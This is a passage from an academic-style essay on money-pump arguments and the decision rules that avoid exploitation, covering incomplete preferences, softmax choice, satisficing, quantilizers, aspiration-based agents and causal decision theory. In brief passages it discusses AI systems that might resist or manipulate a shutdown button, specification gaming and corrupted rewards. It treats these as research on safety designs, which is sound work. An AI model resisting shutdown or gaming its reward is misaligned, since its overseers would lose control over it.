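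Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compares them. On this view, an agent can satisfy Completeness without having ranked every possible pair of options, which nobody has done, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. The agent with the two jobs violates Completeness because it has compared them and still can't rank them.

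### Trading in a circle without minding

The simplest pump against such an agent has two steps. The agent holds A, and the adversary offers to swap it for B. If the agent accepts, the adversary offers to swap B for A−. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may make both and end up with A− when it could have kept A. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would refuse the second swap, because it would prefer B to A−.

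But the agent can also refuse either swap without going against its preferences. If it accepts the first and refuses the second, the adversary has traded job B for job A, which may not be what he wanted. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing and doubts that it would appeal to an exploiter.

Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down, which eliminates the risk. After giving up A, the agent won't take A−, so it keeps B.

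The policy never makes an agent act against a preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. The policy rules out Y, so the agent must take Z. That goes against a preference only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, both options would be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken X.

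This is much easier than what a resolute agent must do when it violates Independence. To keep its million, the resolute agent has to refuse a gamble that it prefers at the time of the offer. The agent with the two jobs only has to choose between options that its preferences don't rank, and it can do so in whatever way avoids exploitation.

### Paying as a precaution

Gustafsson objects that once the agent holds B, it can no longer get A. Its next choice should therefore depend only on its preference between B and A−, not on having given up A earlier. Since it has no preference between them, choosing A− can't be irrational.

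He argues that the mistake must then lie in the first swap. Making both swaps is irrational, he says, because the agent knowingly ends up with a souring of something it could have kept. If a series of choices is irrational and the agent's preferences and beliefs are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. The second swap isn't irrational, so the first must be. Whether the first swap is rational can't depend on what the agent does next, so the agent shouldn't swap A for B when a swap from B to A− might follow, even if it would in fact keep B.

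An agent that takes this precaution escapes the two-step pump but not a longer one. In the longer pump, the agent starts with A and receives up to four offers, which stop once it accepts one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses | What the precaution requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | Goes on to offer 2 | Accept |
| 2 | A−− | Goes on to offer 3 | Nothing |
| 3 | B | Goes on to offer 4 | Accept |
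| 4 | B− | Keeps A | Nothing |

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. So if it refused B at the third, it might end up with B−, which is worse than B, and it couldn't end up with anything it prefers to B. The precaution therefore requires it to take B. At the second offer, the agent chooses between A−− and going on to get B, and could choose either. So if it refuses the first offer, it might end up with A−−, which is worse than A−, and it can't end up with anything it prefers to A−. It therefore accepts the first offer and takes a pay cut in the job it already had.

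This agent pays to protect itself from a choice that it has no particular reason to make. If it follows Thornley's policy, it can refuse the first offer and, having turned down A−, refuse A−− as well. It can then accept B, or refuse B and B− and keep A. None of these choices goes against its preferences.

Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain which policy it will follow when its preferences leave a choice open. His argument for the precaution assumes nothing about what the agent expects, so he says this certainty doesn't affect the argument. It would matter only if breaking the policy were irrational, which would contradict his premise that only what can still happen bears on a choice. Defenders of resolute choice also reject this premise. The premise is harder to defend in this case, because the policy never asks the agent to pass up something it prefers. Even if Gustafsson is right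 that nothing rationally binds the agent to the policy, an agent that reliably follows it loses no money.

### A rule for chance as well

The policy needs more care when chance is involved. Suppose a coin decides which of the two jobs the agent gets. On heads, the agent gets A and can swap it for B. On tails, the agent gets B and can swap it for A−. If the agent would swap in both cases, it never takes anything worse than what it has just turned down, but its average score is lower on both weightings. Without the swaps, it has an even chance of A or B, which averages 6.0 on either weighting. With them, it has an even chance of B or A−, which averages 5.85 on one weighting and 5.9 on the other.

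To avoid this, the agent has to apply the policy to whole plans and reject any plan that is worse than another it could have adopted before the toss. It can plan to swap after heads or after tails, but not both. So what it does after tails depends on what it would have done after heads, a dependence that Gustafsson rules out.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences. At each point, the agent takes the plans it currently finds acceptable, discards any that it ranked below another of them at an earlier point, and picks any of the rest. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. A sophisticated agent needs the discarding step because it works backwards and compares options only locally, so an ordinary rule for incomplete preferences isn't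 enough.

The proofs require only that a chain of options, each at least as good as the next, never leads back to its starting point if any preference in the chain is strict. This is weaker than transitivity. When there is no uncertainty, no pump can force an agent that meets this condition to lose, even if the agent is myopic. That doesn't contradict Gustafsson, whose four-offer pump forces the agent to pay only if it accepts his precaution.

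### Joining the pump to the complete class theorem

Another critic proposed a proof of the missing theorem. If an agent's preferences are cyclic, an adversary can charge it a penny for each trade until it stops, which gives Transitivity. If the agent can't rank two goods, the adversary can swap them in whichever direction completes a cycle, since the agent won't object, which gives Completeness. The complete class theorem then supplies the rest of the proof.

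Thornley answered that the pump establishes only acyclicity, the requirement that strict preferences never form a circle. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin, 2012) makes the same point about the classic pump, which doesn't cover other violations of Transitivity. For example, a coffee drinker might prefer three lumps of sugar to one but be unable to taste a difference of one lump. They are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, so their preferences violate Transitivity even though their strict preferences don't form a circle.

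For an agent with complete preferences, the adversary can get around this. Any small payment breaks indifference, so the drinker prefers one lump to two lumps minus a penny, and two lumps minus a penny to three lumps minus two pence. If the third lump is worth more than two pence to them, they also prefer three lumps minus two pence to one lump. These preferences form a cycle, which the upfront pump can exploit. Mongin describes an earlier extension, by Gustafsson in 2010, that replaces the options with lotteries and so also needs a dominance principle.

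If the agent has a preferential gap between two options, rather than being indifferent like the drinker, a penny's difference needn't make it prefer either one, so the adversary may have no cycle to exploit. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C, but can't rank A against C. A commenter suggested offering it a choice between A and C. If it picks C, the adversary sells it B for a penny and then A for another. The agent has then paid two pence for A, which it could have had for free. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would see that choosing C leads to A minus two pence, and would choose A instead.

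The proposed theorem needs Completeness before it can establish Transitivity or the full Independence axiom. The critic's argument for Completeness works only if the agent doesn't object to swaps, but an agent that follows Thornley's policy objects when a swap would make it lose something.

The critic objected that nobody can exploit a rock either, because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, doesn't maximise expected utility and isn't dominated. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor comparison, since we can describe it as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. His example is an agent, as capable as you like, that prefers A to A− and can't rank either against B. The proof of the complete class theorem fails for this agent because it has no single utility function, so no single number measures how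 well a policy does in each state.

The critic has a point, though. Suppose the agent with the two jobs can also choose by lottery, and calculates each plan's expected score on both weightings. Any plan that no other plan beats is then the best on some weighting between 40% and 60%, by the same geometry that proves the complete class theorem. So within any one decision tree, an agent that avoids dominated plans acts as if it had settled on a weighting at the start. One participant in the debate suggested that this may be a weaker coherence theorem, in which the agent rolls a die to pick a utility function and then follows it for the whole game.

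### What an observer would see

Other critics argued that decision theory is about what agents do, so an agent's private inability to rank A and B is irrelevant if it behaves as if its preferences were complete. After giving up A for B, the agent refuses A−, just as if it preferred B. The longer it lives, the more options it has turned down, and the more its memory of them constrains its choices. One critic thinks it will eventually appear to act on complete preferences, at least if it has already met most of the offers that anyone might make.

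Several runs from a fresh start can show whether an agent has a gap in its preferences, but a single run can't, because any consistent series of choices fits some complete ranking. An agent with a gap may keep A when offered B on one occasion and give it up on another, and it may go on doing both after a small pay rise for A. An indifferent agent would always keep A after the rise. Thornley also thinks that a money pump may give an agent reason to settle some of its comparisons as it meets them, but that the agent doesn't therefore have to settle them all in advance.

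Petersen examines how far this process can go, and argues that an agent that knows the whole decision tree doesn't make its preferences more complete by carrying out its plan. If a mule can't compare hay with water and sets off at random towards the hay, it is predictable from then on, but it hasn't formed a preference for hay. If the tree turns out to have branches that the agent never thought of, its earlier choices can restrict its later ones, but only up to a point. Suppose its options fall into groups, and it can rank options within a group but never across groups. Then it remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are groups, however many choices it has faced.

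The researcher John Wentworth objected that the agent would still complete its preferences, but all at the start, because it somehow picks a plan and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's article supports a proposal by Thornley for AI systems that wouldn't resist being shut down, because they would have a preferential gap between trajectories in which shutdown happens at different times. Wentworth feared that such a system would pick a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button, or one in which nobody does, and then actively defend it. Petersen replied that the proposal needs the agent to be free to pick either plan at the start, and that other parts of the proposal are meant to stop it from interfering with the button.

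Petersen's agent isn't exploitable on either description, so it makes no difference who is right to an adversary who wants the agent's money. The agent may be hard to tell from one that maximises expected utility, partly because both avoid dominated plans, but an observer who sees it start afresh enough times can still find the gaps in its preferences.

### An agent that never moves

Wentworth later proved a small theorem of his own in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024). He considers an agent moving through a series of states in a deterministic process. At each step, the agent picks the next state from those within reach, and only the value of the final state matters. The question is which ways of choosing could be optimal for some assignment of values, excluding the trivial case where every final state has the same value.

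We can find the optimal choices by working backwards from the final states. A state's value is the highest value of any state that the agent can reach from it at the next step. Suppose the agent could go to A or B from either of two states, but goes to A from one and to B from the other. If both choices are optimal, A and B must have the same value, and so must the final states they lead to. If a policy has enough of these inconsistencies to link all the final states, it can be optimal only if all the final states have the same value. The theorem says that the policies with such links are exactly the ones that are optimal only in that case.

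His example is an agent that can go anywhere at any time but always stays where it is. From A it picks A over B, and from B it picks B over A. The same is true of every other pair, so the only values that fit its choices are equal ones.

But nobody can money-pump this agent, because it refuses every offer and so keeps what it started with. It may turn down free improvements, which is a good reason to think that it isn't pursuing anything. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this one gives the conditions under which a utility function fits an agent's behaviour, not those under which an adversary can profit from it. It also isn't specifically about expected utility, because the process involves no chance.

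Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden made the general point in *On Money Pumps* (2001) that behaviour that meets none of the usual consistency conditions can still be invulnerable to money pumps. Suppose an agent, unlike the one that never moves, accepts or refuses swaps between sure things on a whim, but never accepts a souring of anything it has held before. It may trade A for B today and B for C tomorrow, and refuse the same trades next week. No ranking explains its choices, but it never ends up with a souring of what it started with.

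Such an agent could still end up poor. If it has no preference between a house and an apple, it might swap the house for the apple on a whim, because an apple isn't a souring of a house. An adversary would profit greatly from that trade, although it isn't a money pump. Being safe from money pumps is therefore a low standard, which an agent can meet while being bad at keeping what it values. To keep the house, the agent needs to prefer it to the apple and act on that preference, which an agent with incomplete preferences can do as well as any other.

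### Maximising a function of history

In one sense, every agent maximises expected utility. We can define a utility function over the complete histories an agent might live through, including everything it observes and does. A history has a utility of 1 if every action the agent takes in it is one it would actually take in those circumstances, and 0 otherwise. The agent is then certain to get a utility of 1, the maximum, by acting as it does. If it sometimes chooses at random, every action it might take counts as one it would take.

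This is true of the candidate who pays the dean $60 and ends up with the contract they started with. The function assigns a utility of 1 to the history in which they pay three times and 0 to any history in which they keep their money. Such a function also exists for the agent that never moves and for the one that trades on a whim. Since one exists for every possible agent, its existence doesn't show whether an agent can be exploited. We also can't use it to predict what the agent will do, because we have to know that before we can write the function down.

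A claim that an agent maximises utility has content only if something limits what the utility can depend on. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has content when the outcomes are sums of money or jobs, but loses it if each outcome includes the agent's whole path to it. This is why Gustafsson limits how finely we may divide outcomes. Wentworth's theorem sets a limit by assuming that only the final state has value. An agent that follows Thornley's policy chooses partly based on what it has turned down, so it doesn't fit this setting unless the state includes its memory. But if the final state records the agent's whole past, the state's value can depend on that past, and any policy will fit some assignment of values that aren't all equal.

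Preferences about history can be meaningful. Someone may want to have kept their promises, or to have settled a dispute by a fair procedure, and we can say so before we see what they do. But if a utility function can depend on anything in the agent's past, even an agent that pays the dean may be maximising one.

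## Rules that choose at random or settle for enough

Some decision rules let an agent choose the worse of two options even when it knows which is better. The agent may choose partly at random, accept anything that is good enough, or aim for a particular result and no more. Its preferences can still satisfy all four axioms, in which case the pumps described so far don't work on it. But an adversary who controls the agent's options may not need a pump, because he can offer it a worse version of what it has and wait for it to accept.

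### The price of a random choice

Under softmax choice, better options are more likely but none is certain. An agent that values option i at vᵢ picks it with probability

exp(vᵢ/T) / Σ exp(vⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over everything on the menu. T is called the temperature and has the same units as the values. When T is very low, the agent nearly always takes the best option, and when T is very high, it picks almost evenly. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an equivalent rule in 1959, and economists use it to describe people who answer the same question differently on different occasions.

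Suppose the adversary offers to swap what the agent holds for the same thing minus a payment c. The formula gives the agent a probability of 1/(1 + exp(c/T)) of accepting. It accepts a free swap half the time, a swap that costs T about 27% of the time, and one that costs 5T less than 1% of the time. A higher price therefore brings in more per sale but fewer sales. If x = c/T, the adversary's average take per offer is

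T · x / (1 + eˣ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + eˣ = x·eˣ, or (x − 1)·eˣ = 1, so x ≈ 1.28. At that point, x/(1 + eˣ) = e⁻ˣ = x − 1 ≈ 0.28. The adversary therefore does best to charge about 1.28T, and he makes about 0.28T per offer.

With T = 10 cents, the adversary asks for 12.8 cents and the agent agrees about 22% of the time. Over a thousand offers, the agent loses about $28, give or take a couple of dollars by chance. The adversary loses nothing when the agent refuses.

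Foreseeing the remaining offers doesn't help the agent. They will come whatever it answers now, so the difference between accepting and refusing is still c. If the adversary offers at the start to go away for $27, an agent that foresees the loss of $28 will almost certainly pay.

The adversary can also put many copies of the same bad offer on one menu, because each copy has its own chance of being picked. With n copies, the best price for him satisfies (x − 1)·eˣ = n. For a thousand copies, that is about 54 cents each. The agent then picks one of them 82% of the time and loses an average of 44 cents per choice.

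The agent can prevent this by removing every souring of what it holds from its options before it randomises. The chance of accepting such a swap is then zero at any price and for any number of copies, while its other choices stay as random as before. The agent loses very little by doing this. An agent that randomises to try unfamiliar things learns nothing by paying for what it already has, and one that randomises to keep an opponent guessing can still do so among the remaining options.

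Whether people are vulnerable to this drain depends on why their choices vary. *Stochastic choice and preferences* describes several kinds of explanation. People may fail to pick the best option for them, or they may randomise deliberately, for example to hedge or to minimise regret. Someone who is hedging has no reason to accept a souring, because it is no better than the original whatever happens.

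Models that add noise to the value of each gamble tend to predict many more violations of dominance than experimenters observe. *Dominance and transitivity* reports overall violation rates of 4% to 18%. When the dominance was easy to see, almost all the violations came from people who systematically preferred gambles with a narrow range of outcomes. They chose the worse gamble 28% to 45% of the time, after correcting for random error. An adversary would do better to offer these people narrow-range gambles than to wait for random errors.

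### Settling for enough

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any option that reaches some threshold. Suppose an agent holds something worth 100 and picks at random between options worth at least 60, with no preference for what it already holds. If the adversary offers to swap the agent's holding for something worth 60, the agent has an even chance of accepting. After ten such offers, the chance that it still holds the 100 is about one in a thousand. Once it holds 60, it refuses anything lower, so the adversary can take at most 40 in total.

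If the agent's only aim is to have at least 60, it has lost nothing it cares about and is maximising expected utility, like the agent whose only aim was to end up with £1,000. But if it would rather have 100 and settles for 60 anyway, the adversary may have left it with a souring of something it could have kept.

The floor of 60 is less secure when the adversary can use lotteries. Suppose the agent accepts any prospect with an expected value of at least 60, and the adversary offers to swap its 100 for a ticket with a 60% chance of paying 100 and a 40% chance of paying nothing. The agent may accept, and if it wins, the adversary can repeat the offer. An agent that accepts five times has less than an 8% chance of ending up with anything. A satisficer that works backwards would avoid this, because it would see that accepting two tickets in a row has an expected value of only 36. A myopic satisficer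 would find each ticket acceptable because it judges them separately.

Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, examine agents who look at one previous buyer of a lottery and buy it themselves if that buyer had a good result. Suppose a trader sells a lottery that pays the buyer a penny with probability p and otherwise costs them £100. A share p of the agents see a good result and buy, and each buyer loses about (1 − p) × £100 on average. The trader earns most when p = ½, which brings in almost £25 for every agent he approaches.

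Rubinstein and Spiegler show that this kind of exploitation can also occur through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. In an earlier version, *Money pumps in the market* (2006), they add that the market limits how much the agents can lose.

### Picking from the top of a list

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule called quantilizing in 2015. It needs a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps them from the top down until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the top 10%. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero,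 it ends up picking the best action with a nonzero base probability.

The rule is meant for agents whose utility function may leave out something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market but whose utility function doesn't penalize causing a crash. No action is more than ten times as likely under a 0.1-quantilizer as under the base distribution, so the expected harm from anything the utility function omits is also at most ten times as large.

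Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested the rule on three simulated tasks in which the measured score differed from the real aim. In one, a pinball game, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. Quantilizers achieved the real aim better than agents trained to maximise the score in all three tasks, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one. Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if there is no upper limit on how good an action can be in ways the score omits.

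None of this protects the agent if the adversary controls the base distribution. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over the menu, so anyone who adds options changes the distribution. Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer can keep what it has, and the adversary adds the option "keep it and pay £50". With these two options, the agent never pays, because the better option alone fills the top tenth. If the adversary lists the bad option 99 times, nine of the ten options in the top tenth are bad, and the agent pays with 90% probability.

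A softmax agent becomes much less likely to accept as the price rises, but a quantilizer would be just as likely to accept at £5,000. Its choice depends only on how the options rank, and the bad ones rank second at any price. The adversary can also present the same menu again the next day.

The adversary may find the agent even easier to exploit if it can't tell good options from fakes. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) explores every state, then picks at random among those where the reward it observes reaches a threshold. It does well if only a small share of states give a false reading. But if ten states have a truly high reward and an adversary adds ninety that only appear to, the agent picks a fake nine times out of ten.

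A base distribution taken from past human behaviour is harder to tamper with. If nobody has ever taken an option, its base probability is zero and the agent won't choose it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents making extreme options improbable as an appealing idea, but raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. A patient adversary could first influence the people whose behaviour the agent will copy.

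Ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI mentions. If each of three choices can be up to ten times as likely as under the base distribution, a particular series of three can be up to a thousand times as likely. This is dangerous when the harm comes from the combination of choices. Separate fees only add up, so if the people in the base distribution lose a penny per offer on average, a 0.1-quantilizer loses at most 10p per offer on average. Those losses can continue for as long as the offers do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to decisions made step by step, assuming that costs are independent across steps.

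### Aiming at a target

*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) is a series of articles on agents that try to meet a target instead of maximising anything. In the simplest case, the target is a specific value for the expected total of some quantity. The agent can meet it by passing the target from one step to the next and adjusting it along the way.

Suppose an agent wants to raise £55 on average by selling a lamp. A shop will pay £40. At a fair, if the weather is dry, the agent can choose between a buyer who pays £50 and one who pays £90. If it rains, the only buyer there is a dealer who pays £30. The probability of rain is ½.

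1. The agent works backwards to find the lowest and highest average it could get from each point. This gives £50 to £90 at a dry fair, £30 at a wet one, and therefore £40 to £60 for going to the fair.
2. The target of £55 lies within the range for the fair, so the agent can go there. If no action's range had contained the target, it would have randomised between one that falls short and one that overshoots.
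3. Since £55 is three quarters of the way from £40 to £60, the agent sets its next target three quarters of the way up whatever range it finds. That is £80 if the weather is dry and £30 if it rains, which average £55.
4. At a dry fair, it sells to the £90 buyer with probability ¾ and to the £50 buyer with probability ¼, which averages £80.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, prove that a general version of this method achieves the expected total the agent aimed for at the start. It does so because, at every step, the new targets average out to the old one and each remains within reach. The proof assumes a correct model of the probabilities, a finite process that never returns to an earlier state, and a feasible initial target. The agent also has to remember its current target.

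Their version allows targets for several quantities at once, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. The range becomes a region with many corners, which would be slow to compute. They replace it with a simpler shape (a triangle, if there are two quantities) whose corners are the expected totals of a few reference plans. The agent tracks where its target lies within that shape.

Suppose the adversary offers £55 for the lamp at the dry fair. A satisficer that wanted at least £55 would be content with this, although it would then average only £42.50 over both kinds of weather. The aspiration-based agent now has a target of £80, so it can sell to him only if it balances this with a large enough chance of selling for £90. Offering repeated lottery tickets fails for the same reason. An agent that aims for 60 and swaps its 100 for the first ticket raises its target to 100 if it wins, so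 it refuses the second. As long as the agent is free to refuse an offer, the offer can only widen the range of totals it can reach, and the adversary can't push the average below the target.

The agent gives up gains in return for this security. If someone at the dry fair offers £200, an agent with a target of £80 can't simply accept. It could take the £200 with probability 1/5 and otherwise sell to the £50 buyer, which again averages £80. So an adversary who waits at the fair with £50 will usually get a lamp that someone else wanted for £200. There is no limit to the gains the agent can forgo, because they depend on how good the best offer is. An agent that holds £100 and aims for exactly £60 does even worse, because it has to get rid of £40 on average even if nobody asks for it.

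A target of "at least £60" avoids this at first. But Dima and colleagues note that their method can narrow the target range at later steps until it excludes the maximum, so an agent that begins as a satisficer may later turn down the best option. They chose this deliberately to avoid the extreme actions that maximising can lead to.

The guarantee also covers only the average. An even chance of £0 or £100 meets a target of £50 just as well as a certain £50 does. An agent can usually meet a target in several ways, so Dima and colleagues suggest choosing among them by other criteria, such as low variance or closeness to a default way of behaving.

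### What stops the drain

The loss is bounded if the rule takes account of what the agent already holds or has turned down in a way that makes each new loss harder to accept. The satisficer with a threshold of 60 does this by judging everything it would have after the swap. If it judged each deal separately and accepted any fee up to 40, it would lose 40 every time.

A satisficer can still be exploited if its standard falls with each loss. One that accepts anything worth at least 60% of its current holding can go from 100 to 60, then to 36, and have less than 1 left after ten swaps. Learning from past results isn't enough to prevent exploitation either. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) discusses bidders who adjust their bids to past results. An auctioneer can earn more per round from some of these bidders than from the best one-off auction by changing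 the lowest bid he will accept. Other learning rules, if all the bidders use them, limit his average revenue to what the best one-off auction would earn.

The softmax agent also needs a longer memory. Suppose it likes red and blue mugs equally and refuses only sourings of the mug it currently holds. The adversary offers to trade a blue mug for the agent's red mug and 12.8 cents. Once the agent has accepted, the adversary offers a red mug for the blue one and another 12.8 cents. Neither offer is a souring of the mug the agent holds at the time, so the adversary again makes 2.8 cents per offer. If the agent also remembers the red mug it gave up, it refuses to take it back at a loss, and the adversary has to find a new kind of mug for every payment.

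## Offers from someone who predicts you or knows more than you

An agent that never randomises and always takes the option with the highest expected utility can still lose money to an adversary who knows more about what he is selling or can predict what the agent will do.

### When the offer is evidence

Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing to a buyer, and a seller offers it for $40. The item is worth $50 on average, so buying it seems to gain the buyer $10. But if the seller knows which items are worthless and offers only those, the buyer loses $40 every time.

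The buyer should use the probability that the item is good given that the seller has offered it. Here that probability is zero, so buying has an expected value of −$40, and declining has the higher expected utility after all. More generally, suppose the seller offers every worthless item and a share s of the good ones. An offered item is then good with probability s/(1 + s), and the buyer should pay $40 only if s is at least two thirds. The buyer needs some idea of how the seller decides what to offer, but doesn't need to know what the seller knows about the item.

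Economists call this problem adverse selection. In 1970 George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show that it can stop trade altogether. Suppose the owners of good items won't sell for less than $80, and buyers who can't tell good items from worthless ones will pay at most $50. Only worthless items are for sale at that price, so buyers who realise this pay nothing. Selling a good item at $90 would have left both sides $10 better off. Buyers who decline keep their money safe, but they miss the deals that better information would have made possible.

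Disliking risk is a poor substitute for thinking about the offer. Suppose an agent follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and values every dollar equally. It values an even chance of $100 at $25. If it thinks a worthless item has an even chance of being worth $100, it will refuse to pay $40 for the item but will buy it for $20.

As Gustafsson holds, losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality, since the buyer may have had no reason to suspect the seller. A buyer who knows that the seller selects which items to offer, but still treats the item as a random one, has made a mistake in its beliefs, and it could make the same mistake with preferences that satisfy all four axioms.

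### The Adversarial Offer

A seller who can predict the buyer creates a harder problem, because the buyer's choice is then evidence about what is for sale. Decision theorists disagree about whether the buyer should use that evidence. Under causal decision theory, the buyer should choose the option whose effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed its beliefs about everything the choice can't affect. Under evidential decision theory, it should evaluate each option using the beliefs it would have after learning that it had chosen that option, and choose the one with the highest expected utility.

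Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case in which evidential and causal agents choose differently. An agent can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one with $1,000 in it. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An evidential agent takes only the closed box, because it then expects to find the million. A causal agent takes both, because the contents are settled and both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone. The causal agent will probably end up poorer than the evidential agent, but nobody has taken money from it.

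In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe an "Adversarial Offer" in which a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no way to randomise that she can't foresee.

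| The seller predicted that the buyer would | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the first box | Empty | $3 |
| Buy the second box | $3 | Empty |
| Buy neither | $3 | $3 |

A causal buyer can't change yesterday's prediction, so it asks how likely each box is to contain money. At least one box is always full, so the two probabilities add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least ½. The buyer expects that box to contain at least ½ × $3 = $1.50 on average, so it buys the box for $1 and expects to gain at least 50 cents. But whichever box it buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted the purchase and left that box empty. A purchased box therefore contains 0.25 × $3 = 75 cents on average, and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents. Once it has paid, the buyer agrees with this estimate and regrets the purchase. An evidential buyer makes the estimate beforehand and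 buys neither box.

The buyer knows all the rules here, including how accurate the predictions are. The seller needn't know what is in the boxes. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, a third party could make the prediction and fill them.

They turn the average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. The causal buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays. It could have kept its 20 cents by refusing every offer. The agent with the sure million loses $15,000 to the same kind of money pump, since both agents pay to stop themselves from accepting a later offer. But this buyer doesn't violate Independence. It ranks its options by expected utility on both days, but with different probabilities. On Monday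 it thinks the seller has probably predicted Tuesday's purchase, and on Tuesday it treats the purchase as unrelated to her prediction.

In a related case from *Frustration and Delay*, an agent can take one of two boxes now, or take $1,000 with no conditions and choose between the boxes in five minutes. An agent that follows causal decision theory turns down the money, even though it can foresee that this will leave it $1,000 poorer and no better off in any other way.

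### Whether anyone could predict the buyer

The seller only has to predict the buyer slightly better than chance, which matters because a causal theorist may reply that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. One box still looks worth at least $1.05 to the causal buyer, but the box the buyer chooses contains 94.5 cents on average. People are probably more predictable than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds, although its opponents had good reason to be unpredictable.

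Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends causal decision theory and gives a reason why some choices might be much harder to predict. He discusses a different problem, Newcomb insurance, where a participant takes one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor got it right. If participants use causal decision theory to compare complete plans, leaning towards either number of boxes makes the other look better. Neal imagines them pressing a button to switch between the two until a hidden timer runs out. The final choice then depends on the exact moment of the last press, which stray thoughts or an uncomfortable chair could affect. He argues that predicting it even 80% of the time would require simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. The predictor may have a good record with other people, but that record is weak evidence about participants who know that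 they have been wavering.

A buyer in the Adversarial Offer could waver in the same way, since leaning towards either box is a reason to think it empty. If the seller can't tell which box the buyer will end up with, the purchase is profitable for the buyer. But if the buyer is a computer program that uses no randomness and the seller has its code, she can run it and see which box it finally chooses. Neal has an answer for simulations too, at least in his own problem. If a simulated participant is conscious and can't tell that it is simulated, every participant has to consider that their own choice may determine the prediction. Causal decision theory then recommends the same plan as evidential decision theory.

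### Whether causal decision theory says to buy

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the claim that a causal theorist should buy a box. He thinks an option is rational only if it maximises expected utility given what the agent believes at the moment of choice, when it knows what it is about to do. No option here meets that condition. An agent about to buy either box should think that box is probably empty and prefer the other. An agent about to refuse both should think both are probably full, and so prefer to buy one.

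Schwarz concludes that the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than an evidential buyer and has no reason to pay the 20 cents. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable, and neither is indecision. Schwarz thinks that buying neither box is then intuitively better than buying one, though he could understand someone who said that rationality doesn't settle the matter. He adds that an agent who expects to foolishly buy a box on Tuesday may reasonably pay on Monday.

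This stops the theory from giving bad advice, but only because it gives no advice in exactly the situation that an adversary would try to create. Schwarz also discusses a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in which his own version of the theory does tell the agent to make a losing trade. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the circle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box that she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. Suppose the agent has picked A. If it is going to keep A, then A is probably empty and B probably contains $100. If it is going to swap, then A probably contains the debt and B is probably empty. Either way B is $100 better, so the agent pays $60 for it and probably ends up with an empty box. An evidential agent keeps its first box and breaks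 even. Schwarz replies that the set-up favours evidential agents, much as Newcomb's problem does, because the predictor puts the debt in an agent's first box only if she expects the agent to swap.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a similar defence of the Monday payment, that an agent's view of a choice can reasonably change over time. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to one box before the predictor examines it, but takes both boxes afterwards. They answer that the agent's view changes there because it can influence the prediction only before the examination. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. They also consider a causal agent that follows the plan it would have committed to on Monday, like a resolute agent. This agent saves the 20 cents, but if it faces only the two boxes, it has no earlier plan to follow and still loses 25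 cents on average.

### Caution as a defence

Some rules that depend on more than the expectation do better against this seller. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a buyer that considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for that option. For each box, the worst distribution is one on which that box is probably empty, so the buyer declines both. This buyer would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two boxes are better than one on every distribution.

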